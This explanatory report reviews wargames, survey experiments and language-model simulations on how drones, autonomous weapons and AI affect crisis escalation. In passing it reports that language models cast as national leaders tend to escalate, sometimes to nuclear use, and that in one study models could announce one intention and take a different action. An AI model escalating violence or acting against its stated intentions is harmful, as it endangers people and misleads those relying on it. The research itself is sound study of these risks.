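# Wargame and Experimental Evidence on AI, Automation and Crisis Escalation

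## How researchers study escalation in crises that have not happened

Armed forces have begun to use machines for some of the work that people used to do in an international crisis. More than 80 countries operated aerial drones by the time of Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), a study of how officers react to losing one. In July 2023, the US Department of Defense was testing five large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, for military planning, according to a press report cited in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Political scientists, military researchers and, more recently, computer scientists want to know whether such machines make a crisis more or less likely to grow into a war. They cannot start a real crisis to find out, so they invent one, have people or language models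 make the decisions, and record what happens.

### Escalation and its ladder

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or geographic scope of a conflict. Strategists call it vertical when one side uses a new kind of weapon or attacks a new class of target, and horizontal when the fighting spreads to new territory. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, counts an increase as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one side considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may not share them. In 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a strike in Bosnia because the missiles suited the target. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not seen cruise missiles used in that conflict before, saw the choice as a major escalation.

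A government can therefore escalate without meaning to, and the RAND study sorts escalation by how it comes about. Deliberate escalation is a choice, as when Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of strangling the British war economy. Accidental escalation begins with something nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Inadvertent escalation occurs when leaders intend an action but not its effect on the other side. When UN forces drove into North Korea in late 1950, Washington had dismissed the possibility that China might intervene. China sent in its army, and the war lasted two more years.

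Each type of escalation also calls for a different remedy. Threats may deter a government that is deciding whether to escalate, but they are useless against inadvertent escalation, because the leaders do not realise they are making that choice. Learning the other side's thresholds and being explicit about one's own can help prevent it. Preventing accidents requires training, reliable equipment and firm rules for the forces at the front. A finding of "more escalation" with machines is therefore of little use to a government unless the study also shows which type occurred.

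To compare how far different players escalate, researchers have mostly used a scale taken from the American strategist Herman Kahn. His book *On Escalation* (1965) describes an escalation ladder, which ranks possible actions on 44 rungs in seven groups. The ladder starts with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously (The Harvard Crimson, 1965), and ends with "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. Nuclear weapons are first used at rung fifteen, and the historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using them after that. Kahn argued that even a nuclear war might escalate in steps, but he also warned against treating the ladder as a template for every crisis. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) repeats that warning in an article comparing the ladder with the war in Ukraine. It found that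 the war followed the sequence fairly well, though it skipped a handful of rungs and reached others late.

Experimenters have used this metaphor to measure escalation. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cut the ladder to 30 options, from total surrender to thermonuclear launch. Rivera and colleagues gave their players 27 possible actions, sorted them into six grades of severity and scored each grade: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for leaving things as they are, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear use. The formula is 2^x − 4, where x is the grade from 1 to 6, so the gaps between grades widen as severity increases. One nuclear strike adds as much to a country's score as five acts of non-violent escalation, and cancelling it would take thirty acts of de-escalation. Rivera and colleagues based the weights on their estimate of the harm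 and the risk of retaliation that each grade carries, and they scored the same runs on two other scales as a check.

The ladder is a flawed picture of real conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* points out that "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing takes effort and purpose, while states slide into wars and usually find it easier to escalate than to come back down. The paper instead compares escalation to a steep mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom. The ladder's rungs also have no natural order. It is unclear whether the first conventional bombing of a city is worse than the first gas attack on a military target, but any single scale has to rank them.

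### Why the historical record is not enough

Real crises can't show directly how a technology affects escalation, because each happens only once, either with the technology or without it, and researchers never see the other version. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Lin-Greenberg opens with two cases that resemble a natural experiment. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with people aboard, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in about a month, and Russia might have retaliated for a second loss of any kind.

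Researchers have too few cases to average out such accidents of timing. New weapons have short histories, and governments classify much of the data that exist. Wars that began without leaders' authorisation, the outcome that people worried about machines fear most, are rare, according to an analysis from the MIT Center for International Studies. No two states have ever fought a nuclear war, as Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Payne observes that writers on AI and nuclear strategy long had to theorise about how an AI system would reason in a crisis without any data on AI systems making such decisions.

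Researchers who study invented crises mostly accept that data from real ones are better evidence. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, an assessment of wargaming as a research method, advises scholars not to use wargames wherever real data are available, because the games are expensive and it is hard to show that their results apply outside the game.

### Four instruments

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict. A tabletop exercise is a wargame that consists of discussion. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) limits the term "wargame" to events with human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that follow from the players' choices. This definition excludes questionnaires and computer simulations. Research on machines and escalation uses both of these, as well as two forms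 of wargame. The four methods differ in what the researcher varies, what counts as one observation, and what gets recorded.

The simplest method is an exploratory wargame played once. Designers build a scenario around a new problem and watch experts play it. This yields a single observation, with no second game for comparison. The record consists of the players' moves, their arguments about those moves and a debrief in which they explain their decisions. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, RAND, 2020) drew on a game of this type, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Autonomous systems can select and carry out some actions without a human decision on each. Such a game can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to test, but it cannot show how often the mechanism would operate, or whether the same players would have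 reached the same outcome with crewed ships and aircraft. A wargamer on a podcast from IDA, a US defence research institute, flatly rejected the idea that one run of a game can predict real life.

In a comparative wargame, the researcher runs several games that are identical except for one factor and assigns players to them at random. Players differ in how hawkish they are and how much they know about air defence, for example, but random assignment keeps such differences from systematically favouring one version. A gap in results between the versions therefore points to the factor that varied. Lin-Greenberg split 28 people with military experience into seven teams. All of them read that a missile had brought down an American reconnaissance aircraft near the border of two fictional countries. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed plane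 whose four crew members had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for its commander.

That design yields seven observations rather than 28. Lin-Greenberg counts each game as one observation because crisis decisions are collective, and officers who have agreed on a plan together do not provide independent evidence. Seven is too few for ordinary statistics, but the detailed record at least partly makes up for this. Note-takers logged each team's deliberations and final plan, then asked every team the same questions. Lin-Greenberg had written down beforehand what talk to expect if his theory was right, such as more language of punishment after the loss of a crew, so the transcripts could count against the theory as well as for it. The players also came up with their own responses rather than choosing from a list that might have steered them.

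In a survey experiment, respondents read a short scenario whose details vary at random and pick an answer from a list. Each respondent is one observation. Lin-Greenberg gave 158 US military officers a scenario much like the one in the games and asked them to choose among five responses, ranked from no action through a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions and a show of force to a limited airstrike on the missile site. Because a questionnaire costs less than a wargame, the experiment could also vary what happened to the pilot of the crewed aircraft, who died in some versions and was captured or rescued in others. This separates the effect of a death from the effect of having a person aboard. However, the officers don't discuss the decision or influence one another, and the survey records only a rating from each officer, not the reasons for it.

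The newest method replaces human players with language models, which researchers prompt to act as leaders or advisers in a simulated crisis. Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of one model each govern an invented country for 14 simulated days, while a separate model summarised the consequences of their actions after each day. They tested five models in three opening situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 runs. Payne set three newer models against one another and against copies of themselves in 21 games, varying the scenario and whether the players faced a deadline. In both studies, the players saw descriptions of the possible actions but not the researchers' severity scores.

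These simulations produce a large written record. Rivera and colleagues collected private reasoning from every country on every turn. Payne's models had to assess the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announce an intention and then choose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They wrote about 780,000 words over 329 turns. Payne also simulated accidents by having the program occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only the affected model was told that the change was accidental.

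These studies normally treat one run as the unit of observation. Running the same model again does not bring in new people with new habits, as adding a second team of officers does, so a thousand runs measure one model very well but provide little evidence about others. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare this to weighing meat a hundred times on a butcher's scale that reads heavy, which gives a precise figure that is still wrong. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, addresses a related gap by varying the type of player, with 107 national security experts and simulated players in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China.

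### Four roles for a machine

These studies all concern machines in crises, but the machines play very different roles. In Lin-Greenberg's games, for example, the machine is an unarmed drone that a person steers remotely. Once it is shot down, it plays no further part. Everything that follows depends on how people feel about losing it and what they think they must do in response.

If the drone instead carries missiles and software that returns fire before anyone at headquarters has heard about the attack, the software's settings and speed shape the first exchange. The officers' feelings about losing a drone come too late to affect it. NDU Press (2023), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, describes lethal autonomous weapons as platforms that select and engage a target with minimal human input, and this drone fits that description.

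In another version, the drone is again harmless, but a program at the operations centre recommends bombing the missile site. The machine is now an adviser. Such a program is called a decision aid, meaning software that analyses a situation or recommends an action while a person keeps the decision. Researchers need to study both what the program recommends and whether the officers follow the recommendation. Lastly, a government might let software choose the response, which makes the machine the decision-maker. Language models have this role in the simulations of Payne and of Rivera and colleagues.

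A finding about one role does not carry over to another, because a different person or machine makes the decision to escalate in each. If officers respond mildly to a lost drone because nobody died, that gives no reason to expect an autonomous missile battery to hold its fire. If a language model playing a president orders a nuclear strike, that shows how the model behaves under those instructions, but only a study with human participants can show whether a human president would follow the same model's advice. Rivera and colleagues note that the roles could merge, since leaders who come to rely on an adviser may carry out its proposals with hardly any thought, which in effect leaves the software in charge. A game played only between models cannot test for this kind of human reliance. A single study may also bear on more than one role. Players in the RAND game suggested that crewed forces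 may deter better than uncrewed ones, a point about what a country puts at risk, while the inadvertent escalation in the same game came from the weapons' own actions.

Researchers have drawn three broad views from this work. Some hold that using machines makes retaliation less likely, because a government that loses a drone has lost no lives and has less reason to strike back. Others hold that speed and delegated control cause unwanted escalation, because machines act before people have worked out what the other side meant. The most recent view is that AI models tend to escalate, and choose violent or even nuclear options when they play a national leader.

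## The view that losing machines instead of people limits retaliation

Lin-Greenberg argues that a government that loses a drone in a crisis will retaliate less than if it had lost a crewed aircraft on the same mission, because no one was on board. He calls this remote-controlled restraint. Most earlier writing on drones had looked at the decision to send them. Leaders send aircraft more readily when no lives are at risk, so many scholars concluded that drones make conflict more likely. Lin-Greenberg grants that states may fly drones, and shoot them down, more often, but he argues that each loss is less dangerous. His claim concerns deliberate escalation, since the officers in his studies know who fired and choose their response. It also assumes that the drone replaces a crewed aircraft, as drones increasingly do.

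### Two reasons to hold back

States retaliate partly to prevent the next attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped deterrence theory, advised that a reprisal should be clearly connected to the offence and in proportion to it. By that logic, losing a drone justifies only a small response. An MQ-1 Predator cost just over $4 million, while the MC-12, a comparable crewed reconnaissance plane, cost $17 million. If planners bomb a missile battery in response to the loss of a Predator, the other side may hit back at something worth far more than the drone. If a crew has died, the proportionate response is larger, and destroying the weapons that could kill the next crew becomes more urgent. Lin-Greenberg calls these motives instrumental and counts reputation among them. He expected officers to worry less about looking weak after losing a machine.

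The other motive for retaliation is anger over a past wrong. In experiments, angry people accepted more risk to avenge a harm, so an angry officer may order a strike that would otherwise seem too dangerous. The loss of a machine should arouse less of this anger than the death of a crew.

The loss of a drone is also easier to keep quiet. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down and captured the American pilot Gary Powers, which led to the cancellation of a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg argues in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, because nobody would have been in prison. This is a guess about history, but his wargames tested the theory under harder conditions, in which the loss could not be kept quiet because the rival's state television broadcast pictures of the wreckage.

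### Seven teams and one missile

Lin-Greenberg ran the games at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory in November 2017. The 28 players played American planners at an air operations centre in Qatar. Half were enlisted personnel and most of the others were officers. Half of all the players had worked with drones or air defences. Their fictional ally, Dakastan, hosts an American airbase and is in a dispute with its autocratic neighbour, Katunia, over an oil-rich border region. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane inside Dakastan's airspace, and some wreckage falls on the Katunian side. Katunia's defence minister praises the forces that fired the missile.

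The four drone teams lost a Predator, and the three crewed teams lost an MC-12. For the crewed teams, the television pictures showed the crew's remains as well as the wreckage. *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg's doctoral dissertation (2019), reprints the instructions, which required each plan to cover what to do about the wreckage and how, if at all, to retaliate.

None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. One moved later flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. A second took the matter to the United Nations and threatened sanctions unless Katunia withdrew its anti-aircraft systems from the border region. It also planned fighter escorts for later drones and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. A third issued a formal protest, raised the alert level of American forces and flew another reconnaissance mission. The fourth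 flew a show of force near the contested region. The drone teams cared little about the wreckage, and the one that considered recovering or destroying it would do so only "if easy".

All three crewed teams recommended strikes. One chose a single missile site, which an American aircraft would hit from inside Dakastan's airspace. Another chose air force hangars, to damage Katunia's capabilities with less risk of killing people. The third planned to strike any Katunian forces that got in the way of a mission to recover the bodies. Two of the three teams sent troops into Katunia to recover the remains, knowing that this was escalatory and breached international law.

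### What the players talked about

The players' discussions fit the instrumental explanation in one respect. All three crewed teams, but none of the drone teams, talked about degrading Katunia's forces. An Army officer on a crewed team wanted to hit a whole company of missile launchers or a command post, so that Katunia would lose more for shooting down Americans. On one drone team, a player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset" and jokingly suggested sending Katunia a bill for it. The team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator".

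The games support the part of the theory about anger less well than the part about calculation. A colonel on a crewed team said that "the gloves are off", and an Air Force officer said that recovering the bodies was automatic. Lin-Greenberg recorded a desire to punish Katunia on two of the three crewed teams and on none of the drone teams. But nobody spoke of "reprisal" or "vengeance", which he suggests may be because training in the law of armed conflict discourages such talk. Most of the discussion in every game was about preventing the next attack. The games may well understate anger, since nobody had really died.

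Lin-Greenberg expected players to worry little about reputation after losing a drone, but the subject came up on three of the four drone teams, about as often as on the crewed teams. Players said that doing nothing would hand Katunia "a win" or put American resolve in question, and some feared that Katunia would shoot at crewed aircraft next. This counts against part of the theory, but it makes the main result more impressive, because the drone teams wanted to respond and still looked for a way to do so short of force. One team agreed to destroy the missile site, then backed down for fear of escalation and settled on a show of force. Its members reasoned that if they controlled the air, they would not have to destroy the missile to show that they could.

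On one crewed team, a cyber operations officer argued for much the same course, which was to move forces into position immediately but use them only if Katunia's behaviour did not change. An aviator replied that Katunia would conclude it could shoot down Americans who had not violated its airspace, and the team overruled the cyber officer. The drone teams had thought a response short of force was enough, but this team, with four dead, disagreed.

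### One chance in 35

If the type of aircraft made no difference, the same three teams would have chosen strikes whichever version they read, and chance alone would have decided which teams read about a dead crew. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven, and only one puts all three striking teams in the crewed group. The probability of this split by chance is therefore 1 in 35, or about 3%, which is below the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

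Lin-Greenberg does not draw statistical inferences from the games. He writes that with so few games, a researcher cannot be sure the difference came from the aircraft rather than from chance or the particular people on a team. Hundreds of games would be ideal, but officers with the right experience are busy and hard to recruit.

Changing the decision or classification of a single team would raise the 3% enough to make the result unremarkable. If the drone team that had agreed to bomb the missile site had stuck to its decision, four teams would have chosen strikes, and the probability that all three crewed teams would be among them by chance is 4 in 35, or 11%. One could also argue that the crewed team that would fire only to protect its recovery mission was not really retaliating. That would leave two striking teams, and the probability that both would be crewed by chance is 5 in 35, or 14%.

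The calculation also assumes that the teams were assigned at random and differed only in the aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's dissertation records two departures from this. Four players arrived without having registered, and he put them together in one team instead of assigning them at random. More seriously, the order of play differed between the crewed and drone teams. Every team also played a round in which a Katunian attack aircraft flew towards the American base. Lin-Greenberg varied whether this came before or after the shootdown, so that one round would not influence the other. But his schedule shows that all three crewed teams played it before the shootdown and all four drone teams played it afterwards. The crewed teams had therefore already spent half an hour treating Katunia as a possible attacker when they learned of the deaths. The games alone can't separate the effect of that half-hour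 from the effect of losing a crew.

### How large the difference is

Survey experiments can avoid both problems because they reach more people and everyone can answer the questions in the same order. Among the 158 US officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey, those who read about a crewed aircraft chose harsher retaliation on average than those who read about an uncrewed one, even when the pilot survived.

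The dissertation gives the size of the effect for 78 officers, most of them majors and nearly all from the Air Force, surveyed in October 2018, and for 1,609 members of the American public, surveyed in July 2017. Both groups read that a rival had shot down either a U-2 spy plane with one pilot or a Global Hawk drone in international airspace. They answered on the same five-step scale as the 158 officers, which runs from no action (1) to a show of force (4) and a limited airstrike on the missile site (5). The public read about a militarily strong rival in some versions and a weak one in others. The officers read only about a strong rival, so the table compares the answers for that case.

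| Aircraft lost | Officers, average response | Officers choosing an airstrike | Public, average response | Public choosing an airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 3.11 | 21% | 2.50 | 6% |
| Crewed, pilot rescued | 3.68 | 32% | 3.18 | 15% |
| Crewed, pilot captured | 3.74 | 26% | 3.36 | 19% |
| Crewed, pilot killed | 4.24 | 57% | 3.48 | 23% |

(The dissertation prints 3.865 for officers whose pilot was rescued, but its own counts of the answers give 3.68.)

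A pilot's death raised the officers' average response by 1.13 points, a little more than one step on the scale. Of the 21 officers who read about a dead pilot, 17 wanted a show of force or an airstrike, compared with 7 of the 19 who read about a drone. The true gap may be wider, because a limited airstrike was the strongest option listed, and some of the 12 officers who chose it after a death may have wanted a stronger one.

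When the pilot survived, the difference was about half as large, at 0.63 points for a captured pilot and 0.58 for a rescued one. These estimates are imprecise because only about 20 officers read each version. The difference for capture was significant only at the 10% level, and the difference for rescue was not significant even at that level. The public sample was large enough to give a clearer answer. Compared with the loss of a drone, the differences in that sample were 0.98 points for a dead pilot, 0.86 for a captured one and 0.68 for a rescued one, all of them significant. About 70% of the effect therefore remained when the pilot was rescued. The pattern also held when the rival was weak.

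This difference is evidence that people do not retaliate only to avenge deaths, since nobody died in either the drone case or the rescued-pilot case. Lin-Greenberg suggests that firing on a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, and that officers treat the pilot's survival as luck for which the attacker deserves no credit. The officers may also have thought the crewed aircraft was more expensive to lose. The surveys did not vary the price separately, so they cannot rule out this explanation. In the wargames, though, players on teams with crewed aircraft discussed the loss of the crew and never mentioned money.

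Individual officers' choices were much less uniform than those of the seven teams. Four of the 19 who lost a drone wanted to bomb the missile site, and nine of the 21 who lost a pilot did not. One lieutenant colonel wrote that the presence of a pilot "should be immaterial to the policy response". Losing a drone instead of a pilot therefore makes a strike less likely but does not rule it out, and a larger set of games would probably have included a drone team that carried one out.

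The officers' written reasons resemble the drone teams' worries about reputation. No officer justified a choice by saying the stakes were low. Of those who lost a drone, 42% cited the need to show resolve or protect American interests, the same share as among officers whose pilot was captured or rescued. After a death, the share rose to 65%. Among the public, 39% said little was at stake when a strong rival shot down a drone, compared with 2% when it killed a pilot. One respondent wrote, "No Blood, No Foul". The officers' averages were also higher than the public's in every row of the table. Voters may therefore be more willing to show restraint after a drone loss than the officers who advise their leaders.

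### What the book adds, and where the evidence stops

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025) presents these experiments alongside historical cases of American and Israeli drone use. It also extends the theory, arguing that a drone attack offends the target's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft, so the target has less reason to retaliate, and that the intelligence drones gather can prevent larger clashes. On this account, drones add rungs to the escalation ladder because states can now fire on each other's aircraft without killing anyone.

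Lin-Greenberg's book adds mostly survey evidence. Alnajar, a reviewer at Kennesaw State University, counts seven survey experiments in it, including the one with 1,609 respondents, but the wargames still involve 28 players, so the number of teams remains small. Alnajar's main objection is that Lin-Greenberg gathers his evidence one incident at a time and then gives policy advice as if drones changed the course of whole conflicts. Lin-Greenberg's wording is more careful in places. He describes the trends as "probabilistic rather than deterministic", according to MIT News, and leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

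Lin-Greenberg had accepted a version of Alnajar's point in the original study. He writes that a state that keeps losing drones may respond more harshly, especially once the losses hamper its operations, and that a state with a small fleet will reach that point sooner. One of his drone teams shows how restraint might end. It had threatened force if Katunia attacked again, so after a second shootdown it would have had to strike or back down. It also planned to send fighter escorts, which would have put pilots back near the missiles. The game ended before either plan was tested.

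Nobody played Katunia, the rival state. Lin-Greenberg wrote its moves in advance, partly to avoid having to judge the outcome of each exchange, which could have let his own expectations influence the game. As a result, the games measure only a first response. They show that American planners preferred a show of force to an airstrike after losing a drone, but not whether Katunia would have taken the show of force as a reason to stop or as a provocation. A mild first response is good evidence of restraint by one side, but escalation also depends on how the other side reacts.

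The players were also American and had military backgrounds, whereas elected leaders usually decide whether to strike and may pay more attention to public opinion. It is somewhat reassuring that civilians in the public survey drew the same distinction between drones and crewed aircraft, but people answering an online questionnaire don't carry a president's responsibilities. Lin-Greenberg lists games with civilian officials and with players from other countries as future work. Players from other countries matter particularly for testing his instrumental mechanism. American officers could treat a Predator as disposable because their air force had others, but planners in a country with only a handful of drones might see the loss of one as a reason to destroy the missile system that hit it.

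## The view that machine speed and delegated control cause unwanted escalation

Lin-Greenberg's teams had time to change their minds. The drone team first agreed to destroy the missile site and then decided against it, which it could not have done if software had already returned fire.

Writers who worry about machine speed mostly fear inadvertent escalation. They argue that autonomous systems will act before people have worked out what the other side meant, and that the other side will respond as though a government had ordered every shot.

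### How a fast exchange could become a war

RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), an essay by the defence researcher Burgess Laird, applies the argument to a future confrontation between the United States and Russia. Before any fighting, a government facing weapons that strike at machine speed has to fear a single attack that cripples its forces, and it has less time to decide what to do. Waiting then looks riskier than striking first. If fighting has already begun, the fear of an equally quick defeat gives the government a reason to escalate, possibly to nuclear weapons.

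Once machines are trading fire, leaders may lose control of the pace. People manage a crisis largely through pauses, in which one side does something limited, waits for a reaction, passes a message and looks for a way out. An exchange that takes seconds has no such pauses. Commanders still want the speed, because a force that acts faster than its enemy can decide has a large advantage in battle. Laird thinks seeking this advantage over a nuclear power is very different from seeking it over a country like Iraq or Serbia, because political leaders need to keep control of events before a clash grows.

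The opponent sees the strikes but has to guess why they happened. Tom Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists whether a person is steering an uncrewed system among the things a rival can't readily verify. A strike that follows from a software setting can therefore look just like one that a president ordered.

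Laird's example of a misread strike is set in the Baltics around 2030. NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, as part of a campaign to drive out a Russian invasion force. NATO sees this as conventional warfare, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same defences and command networks. Moscow may therefore conclude that NATO is trying to disarm it, and may use nuclear weapons while it still can. Crewed bombers could cause the same misunderstanding, and Laird notes that Russia already sees American precision weapons as a threat to its nuclear forces, so the swarms would make an existing danger worse.

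Machines may also make fighting harder to stop. A side that wants a truce might slow its operations and hope that the enemy notices. An officer could take the lull as an invitation to talk, but a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might attack. Software could also misclassify a show of resolve as preparation for an assault. Laird concedes that people misjudge such signals too, but expects machines to magnify the problem.

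The obvious remedy, having a person approve each action, is impractical for some tasks. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, gives the example of defence against automated cyberattacks, where waiting for a human decision would mean losing. Human decisions would also be too slow for systems that protect a vehicle by shooting down incoming rockets. The foundation considers such defensive machines less of an escalation risk than offensive ones, although an air defence system that misidentifies its target could still bring down an airliner. It also expects competition to push people out of the decision process, since the side that decides faster should win.

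### The RAND game, move by move

RAND used the wargame behind *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* to examine this argument. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could produce escalation at machine speed. They set the game in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had autonomous systems and AI.

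The Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves in December 2020. China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that supported Chinese decisions. The attack achieved little because China had done little to modernise its carriers. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with the missile defences on their warships set to full autonomy, while China only watched.

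China next blockaded Japan, but its AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single port. The American side was bewildered and saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian ships from leaving port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their autonomous aircraft.

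Nobody had yet died when Japan and the United States decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties despite their missile defences. The fleets withdrew beyond the range of China's missiles, and China declared victory. The game ended there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

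Wong's team had speculated before the game that robots might destroy only each other and nobody would much care. The game went that way for a while. Then the allies sank the submarine, and Wong recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and made it a different game. This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that people respond far more strongly to the loss of a crew than to the loss of a machine. The sinking also suggests that restraint over lost machines has a limit, since the allies had lost only uncrewed ships and aircraft.

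### Was speed to blame?

RAND lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the insights from the game, and Wong says that the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The one-ship blockade is a good example of unexpected behaviour. But there is little sign that speed caused the main turning points. A blockade is a slow operation, and this one caused trouble because the Americans could not tell what it was for. The allies sank the submarine after judging China's conduct unacceptable. China fired its missiles in retaliation for an attack it understood. The autonomous missile defences, presumably among the fastest machines in the game, provoked no response during the exercise.

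The Sasakawa Peace Foundation stresses two other causes: people could not follow the reasoning behind the machines' actions, and attacking something with nobody aboard felt like a small step. China may have thought that targeting uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, but those attacks brought out the forces that sank its submarine. That is inadvertent escalation by the usual definition, and it could happen with slow machines or remotely piloted ones.

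RAND also inferred that escalation is much more likely, and miscalculation more harmful, when machines make the decisions and people face the danger than when the roles are reversed. It reasoned that people can intervene before a conflict gets out of control, and that losing a machine gives less reason to retaliate. Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge and exposed machines to danger. China did more or less the opposite, leaving many decisions to AI while its submarine carried a crew. However, the allies' caution let China determine when the conflict escalated.

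The explanation is plausible, but a single game can't establish it. The two sides also had different aims and different players, and either could account for China's greater aggression. RAND would have had to replay the game with the arrangements swapped to test the explanation.

The RAND game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, apparently because an attacker who kills soldiers can expect a response. Players seem to have expected little response to an attack on an uncrewed cargo ship. The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared troops stationed abroad to a plate-glass window that an aggressor must break to reach the country behind them. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks 2023) cites the brigade that the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961. RAND nevertheless reports that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones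 may not look like a weaker commitment. An ally might therefore feel as well protected as before even if an enemy has become more willing to attack.

Players also changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve. Handing the decision to a machine can show the enemy that nobody will back down at the last moment. The signal works only if the enemy can see it, and Shugart's point about verification suggests that the enemy often can't. When the allies switched their missile defences to full autonomy near the Senkakus, China did not act, which could have meant that the signal had worked or that it had had no effect.

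The game provides less support for the claim that machines are bad at recognising de-escalation. RAND lists this claim among the implications for deterrence, separately from the insights from play, and says only that machines will "likely" be worse at understanding human signals. No move in the Sasakawa account involves a machine misreading an offer to stop. Sacks writes that recent wargames have demonstrated that autonomous systems are less capable of understanding signals, which is too strong if the RAND game is one of those he means.

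A more basic reason for caution about the machines' behaviour is that people had to invent it. Neither China nor the United States had large forces of this kind deployed in 2020, so there was no real behaviour to copy. A designer who expects machines to be fast and baffling will tend to produce a game that escalates for those reasons. The players' confusion over the blockade and alarm at the first deaths are better evidence because they were real people's reactions, although another group might have dismissed the blockade or negotiated after losing the aircraft. RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. It also suggests studying past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets, which would provide some evidence that does not depend on a designer's assumptions.

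### Safety rules for the South China Sea

Shugart's report for CNAS is about preventing such incidents between China and the United States. He acknowledges that few major wars have begun by accident, but argues that the risk may be higher in this case. An encounter would probably take place in waters that China considers its own and the United States considers international, so each side would blame the other. In early 2024 the two militaries also lacked working communication links like those Washington and Moscow had during the Cold War.

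The most serious problem is the advantage of shooting first. In naval warfare with missiles, a smaller fleet that lands a surprise salvo can become the larger fleet within minutes. Chinese doctrine emphasises sudden attack, and China's missiles would do most damage to aircraft and ships still on the ground or in port. A government that thinks it is under attack, or about to be, therefore has a strong reason not to wait for clarification. These incentives exist without AI, but according to CNAS, faster decisions by machines would strengthen them.

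Existing safety rules do not help much. Some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts around the clock, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart drafted several alternatives, from a simple American declaration to an extensive agreement with China. He then developed a tabletop exercise with Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, and they asked experts to play through a crisis set six years in the future. In the scenario, China was making incursions into disputed waters and airspace, and the United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft, some controlled remotely and others run by AI.

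The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. Shugart gives three reasons. The rules would constrain the United States little, because it would probably program its vehicles to follow them anyway. A public declaration would put pressure on China and let the United States frame any later negotiation. And there would be fewer accidents if only one side's machines behaved erratically than if both sides' did.

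CNAS recommends modest rules. Crewed ships and aircraft would be able to reach uncrewed vehicles by radio where feasible, and neither side would blind the sensors that the other's vehicles use to navigate and avoid collisions. Neither would put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed platform. Apart from the nuclear rule, either side could suspend the measures at any time, so they might lapse in the crisis where they were most needed, as Shugart admits. Governments might want to use uncrewed systems for low-stakes moves in a confrontation, which he calls a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder.

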